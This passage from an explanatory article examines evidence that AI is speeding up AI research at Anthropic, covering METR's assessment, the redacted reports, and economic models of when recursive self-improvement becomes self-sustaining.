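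Earlier evidence had suggested the same. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) calculated that this implied more than twice as much effective output per researcher, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose this and to say which of its conclusions relied on that evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the cuts make the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid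 Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster.

Both reasons may be sincere, but readers have to take a good deal on trust. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration overall.

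### Is it a loop yet?

If better tools made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving, progress would settle at the new pace rather than keep accelerating. Burtsev shows that research can be fast while R is below one, and that R can rise above one before anyone notices an acceleration. To find out whether R is above one, people need to know how much each new model adds to the research that produces the next, and how much harder that research has become.

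AI is also still taking over work from people, which speeds up research but can't continue indefinitely. In the worked example with returns of 1.2, the growth rate doubles only after ten doublings of efficiency, yet Anthropic's rate appears to have doubled in a year. Part of the reason may be that AI's share of the work rose from very little to a great deal. Once AI does all of the work, that source of speed is gone, and progress could keep accelerating or slow down, depending on whether λ is larger than β.

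In September Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly all of it by the end of that year. Growth has to slow as the share approaches 100%, and the last tasks may be the hardest. In Tadepalli's terms, the 26% is evidence about capability, but by his estimates efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

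METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, but METR also saw signs that AI would soon do more of the work alone. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined recursive self-improvement more strictly than most writers do, as an AI designing and developing its own successor with no human help. The company said this had not happened and was not inevitable.

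Naam was more sceptical in his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He saw no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. OpenAI's later figures, which run to October, show agents completing a clearly larger share of tasks, but the length of task they complete reliably has hardly increased. Naam and METR may both be right, because METR's claim covers only well-specified tasks at one company. If people must still define every problem and check every answer, progress on such tasks can double in speed while the research as a whole speeds up much less.

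Tom Cunningham and eight other economists tried to make the question measurable in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that the paper works through a series of simple models of how AI could accelerate AI research. They state the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if a 1% improvement in AI improves research enough to produce more than a further 1% improvement in AI. Burtsev independently reached a very similar threshold, and the returns that Tadepalli calculates must also exceed one for this to happen. Researchers now largely agree on what to measure, but AI companies hold most of the data.

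The economics writer Noah Smith argues that fast progress could matter just as much as an explosion. The growth model gives this some support. When λ and β are equal, progress doesn't accelerate, but the software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in ten years. With returns of 1.2, the same gain takes seven and a half years. Either way, people would have ten years or less to adapt laws and careers that they had planned around today's AI.
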